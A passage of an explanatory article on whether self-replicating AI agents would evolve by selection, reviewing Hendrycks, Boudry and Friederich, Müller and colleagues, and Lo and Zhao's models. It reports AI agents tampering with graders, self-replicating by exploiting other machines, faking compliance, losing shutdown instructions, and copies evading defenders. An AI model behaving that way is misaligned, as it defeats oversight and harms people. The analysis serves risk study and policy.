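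The researchers found that the models changed in consistent directions. Licences moved from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft licences require others to share their modified versions on the same terms), often in breach of the parent model's licence. Models went from supporting many languages to only English. Model cards became shorter and relied more on templates.

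Developers seem to have introduced these changes when they made each child model, so the changes belong mainly to the transmission part of the Price equation. If developers fine-tuned multilingual and English-only models equally often, but usually made the children English-only, the population would shift toward English without any selection. Selection does occur, since far more developers fine-tune some models than others, but developers do both the selecting and the copying. The study also relies on model cards and metadata, which may not match how the models behave.

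#### Personas that users carry from chat to chat

In 2025 some chatbot users began to report personas that appeared in long conversations, claimed to have awakened and often wrote about spirals and recursion. Adele Lopez collected many cases in her essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published that September, and linked most of them to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users posted prompts called seeds, meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chat, sometimes on another company's model. Only the prompt passes to the new chat, and a person carries it there.

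This case is closer to undirected selection than the family trees are. Users choose which seeds to post, but no one manages the whole collection, and a seed that urges readers to share it has an advantage over one that doesn't. Paper chain letters changed in a similar way. Charles Bennett, Ming Li and Bin Ma collected 33 versions of one letter and reconstructed its family tree from the differences people had introduced while copying it.

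The evidence for heredity is weaker than it looks, because two personas can resemble each other without either descending from the other. If GPT-4o tended towards spirals in long, mystical conversations, many users would meet the same persona independently. The telephone experiments of Perez and colleagues showed the same effect on a small scale, with different starting texts converging on the kind of text a model tends to produce. Distinguishing heredity from independent emergence would require comparing chats that began with a seed to chats that didn't, and counting how many new chats each seed led to. Without those counts, nobody can tell whether the more successful seeds became more common, or whether the whole pattern came from one model's tendencies and faded or changed with the model.

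#### Computer viruses

Computer viruses have copied themselves on real machines, without permission, since the 1980s. They differ from one another, they pass their code to their copies, and security software removes some kinds faster than others. So they are the best test of whether copying outside the laboratory leads to adaptation without a designer.

Selection among AI copies appears to have hardly ever been seen outside the laboratory. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Adami and Ször, 2008) describes how malware had changed up to then. Virus writers used programs that disguised each new copy, for instance by encrypting it differently, but every copy kept the function of its ancestor. The paper describes viruses that change their own behaviour and adapt to new defences as something that could be built, and does not report one in circulation.

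A virus that re-encrypts itself each time it copies passes on the program that disguises it, but not the particular disguise. A copy that happens to get past a scanner therefore doesn't pass that advantage to its offspring, which leaves selection little to act on.

Accidental errors are also very rare. If one bit in every 10^15 is flipped, a 10-kilobyte virus would have an error in about one copy in 12.5 billion, and most such errors would either break the program or do nothing.

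Word macro viruses of the 1990s sometimes changed by accident as they spread. They were written in the word processor's scripting language, and Word sometimes garbled the scripts when it copied them. The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev described how this created new variants that no one had written. Some could still spread, because the scripting language could skip over a faulty line and because the damage often fell on a part that copying didn't need. These variants therefore had both variation and heredity. But there is no well-documented case of an accidental error that made a virus better at spreading, and the improvements that mattered came from people who wrote new versions.

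A worm that carried a language model would not depend on such accidents. The model could rewrite the worm's code or instructions, test the change and pass on the version that worked.

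## Would selection produce more capable agents or only better spreaders?

Selection favors traits that help an AI leave more working copies of itself. Intelligence might help, but so might being small, cheap to run or hard to notice. A worm that rewrote its own code could spread faster by shedding most of its abilities. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but manipulates the mammals it infects. A population of AI copies would become more capable only where greater capability led, on balance, to more copies.

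### Earnings, costs and shutdowns

Suppose that agents rent their machines by the day and spend everything they earn on running copies. The number of copies of one kind then multiplies each day by

growth factor = (earnings / running cost) × share of copies that survive the day

with earnings and running cost measured per copy. The table compares a small model with a large one, using illustrative numbers.

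| | Earnings per day | Running cost per day | Growth factor without shutdowns | Copies shut down per day | Growth factor with shutdowns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 30% | 1.05 |
| Large model | 25 | 20 | 1.25 | 2% | 1.225 |

The large model makes a profit of 5 a day and the small model makes 0.5, but a day's profit pays for a quarter of another large copy and half of another small one. If the two kinds start in equal numbers and nobody shuts any down, after ten days there are about six small copies for every large one.

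Shutdowns can reverse this. Suppose hosting companies shut down 30% of the small copies each day but only 2% of the large ones, because the small copies make clumsy mistakes and the large ones pass more easily for ordinary customers. After ten days there are nearly five large copies for every small one. The small model would stay ahead only if it lost fewer than about 18% of its copies a day.

Leaving shutdowns aside, selection favors greater capability when it raises earnings by a larger factor than running costs. The large model costs 20 times as much to run, so it would have to earn more than 30 a day to outgrow the small one. It is unlikely to earn that much on routine work, since customers have little reason to pay 20 times as much for a job that a cheap model does nearly as well. On work that small models can't do at all, the small model earns nothing and the large one easily outgrows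 it.

Crowding also limits small copies, because they compete for the same cheap jobs as they multiply. Once their earnings fall from 1.5 to 1.25, they lose their lead even without shutdowns, and at 1 their number stops growing. Large copies that do harder work could go on multiplying. Hintze cites the ecological principle that two species can't stably share one niche, but small and large agents that did different work would be in different niches, so both might last.

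The shutdown rates are the least certain part of the example, and the large model could easily have the higher one. A large model needs expensive hardware, whose owners can look for it, whereas a small one might run unnoticed on a household device. If the large model lost 30% of its copies a day and the small one 2%, the large model's growth factor would be 0.875 and it would die out.

Replicators also need a minimum level of capability, because each copy must be able to set up another working copy. In Hintze's work, the replicators that used the fewest resources fell below this minimum and drove their population extinct. Above it, selection could quickly shift a population towards smaller models. An agent that rents its model can try a cheaper one by changing a line in its settings, and an agent with its own weights can compress them.

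### Selection for copying alone

The classic experiment on selection for copying alone used RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the virus's RNA in a test tube with building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. In nature, this RNA has to carry genes for the virus's coat and for part of the copying enzyme, but in the tube it needed neither. The researchers let copying run for 20 minutes, moved a small sample into a fresh mixture, and repeated this for 74 transfers. They gradually shortened the time to 5 minutes, which favoured the molecules that finished first.

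The tubes stopped producing infectious RNA after the fourth transfer, and by the ninth no full-length RNA remained. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its length and multiplied 15 times as fast as the original. The shorter length alone would make it multiply only about six times as fast if the enzyme assembled RNA at the same rate. But the enzyme also assembled the short RNA 2.6 times as fast, and Mills and colleagues inferred that the molecule had become better at working with the enzyme.

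*Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) puts the 1967 molecule at 550 building blocks, down from an estimated 3,600, a loss of about 85%. The loss would be 87% using the modern figure of 4,217 for the original length. Some later accounts give a larger loss, including *Viruses and Evolution*, which reports that the RNA shrank from 4,217 building blocks to 218 in 74 generations, or 95%. The figure of 218 belongs to a different RNA, copied by the same enzyme, that researchers described in the early 1970s.

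Selection for copying speed made these molecules much worse at functioning as viruses. The same pressure shrank Ray's programs in Tierra. But selection for speed doesn't always produce shorter replicators. When Levisohn and Spiegelman kept one of the four building blocks scarce, they obtained a variant that was no shorter than the one they compared it with, yet doubled in 1.16 minutes under those conditions instead of 1.81. It also coped better with shortages of the other three building blocks.

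Which abilities the RNA kept depended on what it had to do for itself. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* (Ichihashi and Yomo, 2016) describes a version in which the RNA had to carry the gene for its own copying enzyme, while the mixture supplied the machinery that reads genes. In an ordinary test tube this failed. Mutants with a broken gene multiplied just as well as the others by using their neighbours' enzyme. Broken genes built up, and copying slowed until, after 17 rounds, the researchers could no longer detect it.

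They then divided the mixture into tiny droplets in oil, so that each RNA molecule could use only the enzyme it had produced itself, and a broken gene harmed the molecule that carried it. After 30 rounds the RNA was multiplying more than 100 times as much per round as at the start. After 128 rounds it had gained 38 mutations but had kept nearly its original length and a working gene.

Selection can also strengthen an ability that copying depends on, though it may instead favor replicators that copy without it. In another system that Ichihashi and Yomo review, RNA had to join pieces of RNA together to multiply. After 300 rounds, this ability was 10,000 times stronger. In a separate experiment with the same system, a small RNA that lacked the ability took over within a few hours because it multiplied by a quicker route.

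An agent that rents its model and downloads its scaffold is much like the RNA in the 1967 experiment, because other people supply its most complicated parts. The agent passes on only a few kilobytes of text. Selection on that text would favour skill only to the extent that each copy's own skill helped it multiply.

The droplets suggest that the outcome would depend on whether agents share their money. If a hundred agents paid for new copies from one shared account, a copy that only launched more copies would multiply faster than the ones that earned, and the account would eventually run out of money. If each agent had its own wallet, as in Spore.fun, a copy that earned nothing would disappear. Separate wallets would therefore tend to preserve the ability to earn, though that ability could be quite narrow, such as filling in one kind of form.

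### What survives an attempt to wipe the copies out

In the shutdown example, the hosting companies removed mostly small copies, so the remaining population became more capable. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue more broadly that any attempt to control evolving AI will select for the ability to get around it "unless 100% efficient" (quoted in Boudry, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*). They use antibiotic resistance as an illustration, and conclude that people must have absolute control over how AI systems reproduce.

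A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 copies run on the small model, and defenders shut down half of them each day. The daily growth factor is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the copies are gone in about 24 days. Now suppose ten of the 1,000 happen to rent their machines through a reseller that the defenders don't check, so the defenders shut down only 10% of those each day. Their growth factor is 1.35. The population falls to about 210 by the eighth day, which would look like progress, but more than half of those copies are resistant. By the sixteenth day there are over 1,200 copies, nearly all of them resistant.

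The resistant copies are no better at any task than the others, and the survivors would not need to know that anyone was looking for them. Resistance improves fitness but may involve no capability.

The analogy with antibiotics depends on a supply of variants. In the example without the ten lucky copies, the population launches about 2,000 new copies before it dies out. If one new copy in 10,000 carried a change that made it resistant, the chance of even one appearing in time would be under 20%, and that copy might then disappear by bad luck. A population that started with a million copies would produce about 200 resistant ones. Imperfect control can therefore eliminate a small population of nearly identical copies if it starts early and shrinks the population. The same control would probably fail against a large and varied population.

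RNA experiments had a far larger supply of variants than a population of agents is likely to have. Levisohn and Spiegelman took 19 transfers to obtain RNA that resisted a poison, and Ichihashi and Yomo report that RNA in Spiegelman's system became resistant to another poison, ethidium bromide, after 25 transfers, with three mutations. But each of Levisohn and Spiegelman's tubes held hundreds of billions of molecules, judging from the weight of RNA they reported.

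Agents might make up for small numbers by designing their own improvements. The HUN-REN Centre notes that evolving AI could do this instead of waiting for random mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from quite different bacteria. A language model could similarly predict what it needs to survive, then find and add the code. But to design its own defence, an agent would first have to work out why other copies were vanishing, and copies that have been shut down can't report what happened. Selection doesn't require knowing the cause, but it needs many more copies.

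Defenders can also use controls that slow the growth of any copy that evades them. *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* describes a 2016 proposal by Rast and colleagues to treat HIV with engineered particles that interfere with the virus. If every mutation that evades the particles also weakens the virus badly enough, resistance can't spread. In the example, suppose renting through the reseller raised running costs so much that earnings covered them only 1.1 times. The growth factor of the resistant copies would be 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and they would slowly die out too. Controls on something every copy needs, such as payments or access to a good model, seem more likely to have this effect than a search for one telltale file.

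Boudry accepts that AI agents reproducing in the wild would probably be very hard to eliminate completely, but he expects defenders to adapt, leading to an arms race that neither side wins for good. His main comparison is with computer viruses. A new virus gets a temporary advantage, but security companies update their products long before it reaches every computer, and this has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that people will need docile AI systems to hunt down escaped ones.

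Nearly all improvements in computer viruses came from the people who wrote them, so the history of malware shows that defenders can keep up with human authors, but it is little evidence of how they would do against a population that changed on its own. Human authors are probably harder opponents than blind selection would be, which supports Boudry. But an agent that could rewrite itself would combine an author's ability to plan with a virus's ability to spread, and no past example shows how quickly defenders could respond.

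No one has yet seen AI copies evolve resistance. Müller and colleagues say that the self-copying seen in AI systems so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it could lead to evolution.

### What drift does to refusals and goals

A population could also change in important ways without getting better at anything. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and an agent's owner usually gives it a purpose. If copying is inexact and these traits neither help nor hinder replication, they can drift.

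Suppose that agents rewrite their instruction files whenever they copy themselves, that each rewrite has a 1% chance of dropping a line such as "do not contact people who have asked to be left alone", and that no rewrite ever restores it. After 69 generations, about half the copies have lost the line, however large the population is. That takes about three days if a generation lasts an hour and nearly six years if it lasts a month.

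The loss can also happen much faster, through what biologists call hitchhiking. A copy passes on its whole file, so when a useful line appears in a copy that has already lost the safety line, both changes spread together. If a tenth of the copies had lost the safety line, a useful change in a random copy would have a one in ten chance of arising in one of them. If it did, and then took over the population, the safety line would disappear almost everywhere.

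A trait's exposure to drift depends on where it is stored. Trained refusals are in the weights, so exact copying of the weight file preserves them, and an agent that rents a commercial model can't lose that model's refusals. Refusals are at risk when agents fine-tune or merge their models, or switch to another model. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. The purpose an owner gives an agent is usually in a text file that the agent can edit, so it is likely to be lost first.

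The only direct evidence is the decay of the story and the facts in Hintze's lineages. Nobody has tested whether trained refusals decay the same way in a population of copies. Hintze's paper ends with a request that AI models not make themselves evolve and a warning that a model's descendants would "after enough generations, no longer be you".

Drift may also be slow. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs, which have bred without human control for generations, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Agents that escaped human control might likewise keep much of the character that training gave them.

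Few safety traits would be completely neutral, however. Selection would remove traits that slow an agent's growth, and it would do so faster than drift could. Suppose that an agent's refusals lead it to turn down 4% of its paid work. If running costs stay the same, copies that have lost the refusals would grow about 4% faster per day and go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 225 days. Selection would act even more strongly against an instruction to shut down when the owner asks, because each use would remove the copies that obeyed and leave those that had lost the instruction.

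Some safety traits would help copies survive. An agent that refuses to send spam may keep its email account longer, and one that is honest with customers may get more repeat business. Selection would preserve these traits only when and where they helped copies survive, so an agent could stay honest with customers who check its work and stop being honest with others.

These losses matter even if the copies never become more capable than the original. A model that can already write convincing fraudulent messages becomes dangerous when it stops refusing to write them. The developer's pre-release tests also become a poor guide to the copies' behaviour, because they measured the original. After many generations of rewriting and fine-tuning, an investigator would have to test the descendants themselves, and possibly many of them, because separate lineages can drift in different directions.

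## Does natural selection make AI systems selfish or dangerous?

Escaped copies could lose the safety traits their developers gave them, but a larger dispute is about AI that people still control. Some researchers think ordinary competition among companies already selects for AI that serves itself in ways that harm people. Others think people are breeding AI to be tame, and that evolution becomes dangerous only if AI escapes.

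### Hendrycks's argument

The argument in Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection acts on any population that meets Lewontin's conditions.
2. AI agents will meet these conditions, because firms and armies will use different agents, base new ones on old ones and copy the ones that do best.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.
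4. Competition will keep people from selecting effectively against that behaviour.
5. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and have no motive to cooperate with people.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers are then readier to mate with them. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would leave fewer copies than one that led them to kill other males' cubs. Similarly, suppose that one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it. An agent that is hard to switch off will also tend to last longer.

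Evolution sometimes produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes would protect people. Animals often help others that can help them in return, but people would have little to offer AI systems that do everything better than they can. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI's closest relatives are other AIs, so this would lead AIs to help each other rather than people.

The claim that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions is easy to accept, partly because Hendrycks reads them loosely. He counts almost any resemblance between generations as inheritance, including the reuse of a training dataset. In an appendix he gives a stricter version from Godfrey-Smith, which requires the next generation to retain variation without a bias in how it develops. AI companies introduce such a bias on purpose. If a model lies to its users, the company can train its successor to lie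 less, even if the lying model sold well. In the Price equation, the selection term could favour lying while the transmission term reduces it. Hendrycks doesn't estimate which would be larger.

Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" broadly. His examples include an AI so charming that its users object to losing it, and one that does a job well enough to put people out of work. Almost any successful product that harms someone is selfish in this sense. He also points out that a selfish agent need not hoard power or preserve itself, since it may spread further by giving resources to its offspring. Even if all his premises hold, the conclusion covers everything from an addictive app to an AI that seizes power, and the premises don't establish which to expect.

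Hendrycks also imagines several generations of AI passing within minutes. When companies do the selecting, a generation takes much longer, because they have to build, sell and replace a product. Generations could pass in minutes only if agents copied themselves without waiting for anyone's decision, which is a different situation from competition among companies.

Hendrycks compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion in 1997, with later systems as evidence that competition already erodes safety. People could inspect Deep Blue's explicit rules, whereas later systems learn for themselves in ways their makers can't fully follow. The comparison is good evidence that developers gave up understanding for performance, but much weaker evidence that the systems became selfish.

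### Cowen's objection and a formal model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen could not see how a series of verbal arguments supported the over 80% probability of doom that he attributed to Hendrycks. He asked for a formal model of the kind that biologists and economists routinely build. The model should account for people copying and recommending AI systems that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. It should also allow for contracts that give AI systems a reason to work well, as contracts do for human employees. If the systems did no work at all, people might stop investing in them.

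Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) presents a model that includes rewards for helpful AI but not contracts. It starts from the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them.

In the model, each copy is a fixed amount of computing power, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, a copy is either self-directed or aligned. A self-directed copy spends everything it earns on making more copies. An aligned copy spends part of its earnings on a service to people, so it normally leaves fewer successors. Variants differ in the share of their copies that are aligned, and this share is heritable.

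Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in the shared weights, hits every copy at once. Copies then need someone to restore them, and people try to restore the ones that helped. If people offer nothing except this restoration, the share of aligned copies that selection favours is

aligned share = p / c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a shock in each generation, and c is the fraction of its earnings that an aligned copy gives up. People restore an aligned copy with probability s, their accuracy, and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. The formula applies when s is above one half. The copies' ability to recover on their own, as a fraction of people's ability to restore them, is h. A negative result means selection favours no alignment, and a result above 1 means it favours full alignment.

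The table uses illustrative values, with a shock in 2% of generations and a cost of 5%.

| People's accuracy (s) | Copies' own ability to recover (h) | Aligned share that selection favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% |
| 75% | 0 | None |
| 100% | 0.2 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.5 | None |

A variant with an aligned share of 40% grows about 2% more slowly in normal times. But if people's choices are perfectly accurate and copies can't recover alone, a fully self-directed variant loses every copy in the first shock. Selection can therefore favour helping people, even though no copy cares about people or foresees the shock.

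Butler's suggestion therefore needs a condition, because dependence protects people only if they can tell which copies helped them and treat those copies better. If people restore all copies alike, a variant that never helps benefits just as much from a prosperous human population, so helping brings no advantage, however much the copies depend on people.

Rewards in normal times can have a stronger effect. Selection favours full alignment if (2s − 1) times the reward at least covers the cost, where s is the accuracy. With 90% accuracy and a cost of 5%, the reward must be at least 6.25% of what a copy normally earns. This supports Cowen's view where people can recognise helpful AI and control something it needs. Where AI systems can recover and grow on their own, or people can't tell good behaviour from bad, the model gives results closer to Hendrycks's.

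Lo and Zhao also show how the conditions that favour alignment can fade. Copies may invest in recovering without human help. The population of copies may grow too large for people to help them all adequately. People may also stop checking, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from better-behaved AI whether or not they check.

Even with some alignment, people may not survive. In one set of simulations, the human population eventually declined unless the aligned share rose above 32%. Two runs began identically, but one had five shocks in the first human generation and the other had one. The five shocks slowed the growth of the AI population, which gave people time to increase in number and strengthen the incentive to help them. With only one shock, the AI population grew too quickly and the human population declined towards zero. In 52% of 1,000 runs, people reached the safe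 side of this threshold within ten human generations.

That figure is not a forecast, because Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed copies harm people, and nobody knows the real values of the model's main parameters. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter. For today's commercial models, which depend on companies for their machines, h is presumably close to zero. It would be much higher for agents that could rent or steal machines themselves.

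### Are people domesticating AI?

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that competition among AI companies gives no reason to expect selfish AI by default. They claim that selection reliably produces selfish and domineering creatures only when it is undirected, or "blind", whereas in AI development people direct the selection and mostly want helpful, obedient systems.

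Their main example is dogs. Breeders selected many kinds of dog for meekness, and people often killed dogs that attacked them or prevented those dogs from breeding. Dogs varied, passed on their traits and left different numbers of puppies, so the process met Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced almost the opposite of selfishness. In their view, Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI meets a minimal definition that includes breeding, but then bases his expectations about AI behaviour on wild animals.

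They also borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit from a few parents, change in small steps and face selection that nobody directs. AI development is less Darwinian because companies take ideas from one another, redesign systems wholesale and choose which ones to release.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, so a domesticated population can still be dangerous. Fighting dogs are domesticated, and so would be an AI that an army had bred to kill.

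Hendrycks anticipates part of this objection. He sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because competition pushes people to choose what wins, even when they would prefer something else. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". If one company removes selfish traits and its system performs somewhat worse as a result, another may keep them and take its customers.

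Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which exposed security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards. Hendrycks also notes that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in 20 years, but he gives much of the credit to regulation and wants similar rules for AI.

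Whether competition rewards good behaviour depends on how often customers catch bad behaviour. Suppose that agents willing to break the law earn 10% more than others, that agents are copied in proportion to their earnings, and that customers drop any lawbreaker they catch. The lawbreakers then spread only if customers catch fewer than one in eleven of them per generation. Customers hear about a plane crash within hours, but they may never learn that their agent misled a supplier. Market competition can therefore weed out harms that people notice, much as a careful breeder would, but it works like blind selection on harms they miss.

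Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. They don't think either difference makes selection blind. Breeders guided selection for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, though some of their potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. The comparison with breeding is fair for traits that show up in ordinary use, but less reassuring for behaviour that appears only in rare situations or when nobody is watching.

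### Reasons to doubt domestication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), agree that it matters whether people control reproduction. Their "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios closely match domestication and going feral. They think even the breeder scenario could fail, for three main reasons.

One reason AI could become dangerous is that companies breed it for intelligence. Breeders selected cattle and maize for traits such as milk taste and stalk size, which don't affect whether people can control the animal or plant. People control other species largely because people are more intelligent. Breeding AI for intelligence narrows that gap, which, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes AI more able and more likely to deceive people and escape their control.

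Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with a command line and a bank account can use extra ability to get around restrictions. But he is right that being more capable does not give an agent a motive. Breeding for intelligence makes an agent harder to contain if it has some reason to escape, which could simply be an instruction from a criminal.

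Another reason is that many parties do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. Even if its developer selected for docility, a platform may favour versions that keep users engaged, and attackers may favour versions that are good at breaking into computers. Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues as saying that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without any central plan. He argues that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type, just as dogs have diverged into many breeds. If some breeders have bad aims, the harm comes from those aims rather than from blind evolution, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

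That is a good reason not to call the process blind, but it is less reassuring about safety. If users keep choosing agents that evade filters, evasion will spread whether or not anyone calls the users breeders. The distinction matters more for the remedy, because laws can restrain people who breed harmful agents but can do little about selection in a population that nobody runs.

The third reason is that behavioural tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks would miss the problem about 90% of the time. If customers then gave the system a million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times a day.

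AI systems may also behave differently during tests. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems.

Boudry and Friederich find the argument from deception circular. An AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This objection works if the AI is supposed to be deceiving its breeders deliberately, but selection can produce deceptive behaviour without any intent to deceive. In the experiments by Cicala and colleagues, simple programs evolved to behave differently during a test because doing so helped them copy themselves. Selection could likewise spread AI variants that behave well in tests and badly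 elsewhere, if such variants arise and their bad behaviour helps them spread.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that current models only appear to deceive. A moth whose markings fool birds leaves more offspring as a result, but in his view a language model's spread does not depend on whether a particular lie succeeds. He thinks the model merely continues the kind of story in its prompt, just as it might write a declaration of love when prompted with a romance.

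This matters for deciding whether evolution has been at work, but less for the people the model misleads. It also weakens one of Boudry's claims. He expects a drive for self-preservation to come only from deliberate programming or from thousands (elsewhere he says millions) of generations of blind selection. But if a prompt can make a model act like a rogue AI, a line in an instruction file could do the same and pass unchanged to every copy. If that line helped copies survive, selection would only have to spread it, as it spread file C, rather than build the behaviour from nothing.

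### What the two sides accept and dispute

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing to survive and reproduce without supervision would be a grave danger. Boudry also finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape, by accident or because someone releases them.

Hendrycks thinks that market competition already counts as the dangerous kind of selection. Boudry and Friederich disagree because people still do the selecting. Müller and colleagues agree with Boudry and Friederich on the difference between breeding and blind evolution. They don't claim that AI is already evolving in the wild, but they think current research is moving in that direction. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, but Boudry objects that people still set the tests that determine which of its agents reproduce.

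Researchers also disagree about how near the danger is. In a 2026 letter in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, titled "Domesticated, not feral", Boudry argued that Müller and colleagues' paper in the same journal had overstated how close AI was to a dangerous Darwinian stage. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cited one result in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and another in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other machines.

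The results show that models can perform a step that evolution in the wild would need, though the hacking test used prepared conditions. Boudry is still right that no one has found a feral population, but one obstacle to such a population has become smaller, as Müller and colleagues argue. Anthropic later warned that small models may soon be able to spread across household devices, which makes the shorter timescale more plausible.

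The reply also appealed to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues find it alarming that they and Hendrycks reached similar conclusions from different fields.

Boudry objects that the principle accounts for the harm a new technology might do but not for what people lose by going without it. In his view, excessive caution about nuclear power caused tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible risk may deserve special treatment. The remaining dispute is mostly about how likely the catastrophe is, and neither side offers an estimate.

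The parties also differ on how bad an escape would be. Boudry supports his forecast of an endless arms race by noting that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts. But feral AI might not need people the way a parasite needs its host. In Lo and Zhao's model, copies that can't recover from shocks alone never drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers fall as people become less able to restore them. Copies that can recover alone have no such limit. They would be more like the human hunters who helped exterminate many large animals. Boudry acknowledges this exception but adds that feral AI would have to compete with tame AI.

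### Controls on copying

The measures that each side supports overlap more than their forecasts do.

| Who | Measures they support |
| --- | --- |
| Hendrycks | Safety research; tools to inspect models' inner workings; groups of AIs that restrain rogue ones; regulation; international cooperation to reduce competition; no rights for AI for several decades |
| Boudry | A ban on releasing self-replicating agents; tame AI systems to hunt down any that escape |
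| Müller and colleagues | Complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction; regulation before the danger is obvious |
| Rana and Singh | Risk assessments, lineage records and limits on release |
| Lo and Zhao | Institutions that can identify AI that helps people and direct resources to it |

Boudry and his critics agree that self-replicating agents should be kept out of the wild, so a government could adopt that rule without settling who is right about the timing. They disagree about whether ordinary market competition already produces selfish AI. If it does, a ban on self-replication would leave much of the problem in place, and governments would also have to reduce competition or change what it rewards.

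A ban needs a way to recognise the systems it covers. Rana and Singh propose that risk assessments should check for five properties:

1. The system can create new instances of itself without human help.
2. Its prompts, code or other parts persist from one instance to the next.
3. Those parts can change.
4. A selection pressure favours some versions over others.
5. The system can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud accounts, robots or similar channels.

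An office assistant with a memory and a browser might have four of the five properties, lacking only the ability to create new instances. The Spore.fun agents appear to have all five. A test that measures only capability could miss this difference, since the office assistant may well run on the stronger model.

Rana and Singh would allow release only under limits such as no autonomous purchase of cloud computing, no unsupervised self-deployment, independent logs of risky actions, and shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. They ask for measurable thresholds, but most of these limits are prohibitions. An agent's fitness in a sealed test without outside help would be one useful measure. If it stays below one, a population of such agents will die out unless its fitness improves.

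Penalties that are too harsh can favour copies that fake good behaviour. Lo and Zhao model people testing copies and restricting the reproduction of any that seem self-directed. In their example, the testers misjudge one copy in ten. Helping people reduces a copy's growth by 10%, faking good behaviour by 15%, and escaping to machines outside human control by 20%. Genuinely compliant copies spread fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a penalised copy's successors. Below that range, self-directed copies spread fastest despite the penalty. Above it, fakers spread fastest, because the testers sometimes penalise compliant copies by mistake and, in this model, never penalise fakers.

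If the testers misjudged one copy in five, the range given by the same formulas would shrink to between 16% and 28%. If faking took fewer resources than helping, no penalty would make genuine compliance spread fastest. More accurate tests, and tests that take more resources to fool, would therefore help more than heavier punishment.

Controls that work may also have to stay in place. If people stopped both restricting copies and favouring helpful ones, and helping reduced a copy's reproduction by 5% per generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed copies would fall by a factor of 13 in 50 AI generations, or about one human generation. The change was much slower in simulations where people kept favouring helpful copies. The average aligned share stayed at 87% or more throughout the first human generation, even in a case where it would eventually fall to 20%, below the third that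 people needed to survive. People who checked such a population in the first few decades would find it mostly well behaved.

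## How does selection compare with agents that improve themselves on purpose?

An agent that can rewrite its own files can look for a helpful change, test it and keep it, rather than wait for one to appear and spread by selection. Lo and Zhao compare the two routes mathematically in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (November 2026), asking how long a population takes to recover when a change in its surroundings makes its old habits unsuitable.

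### A population with the wrong habits

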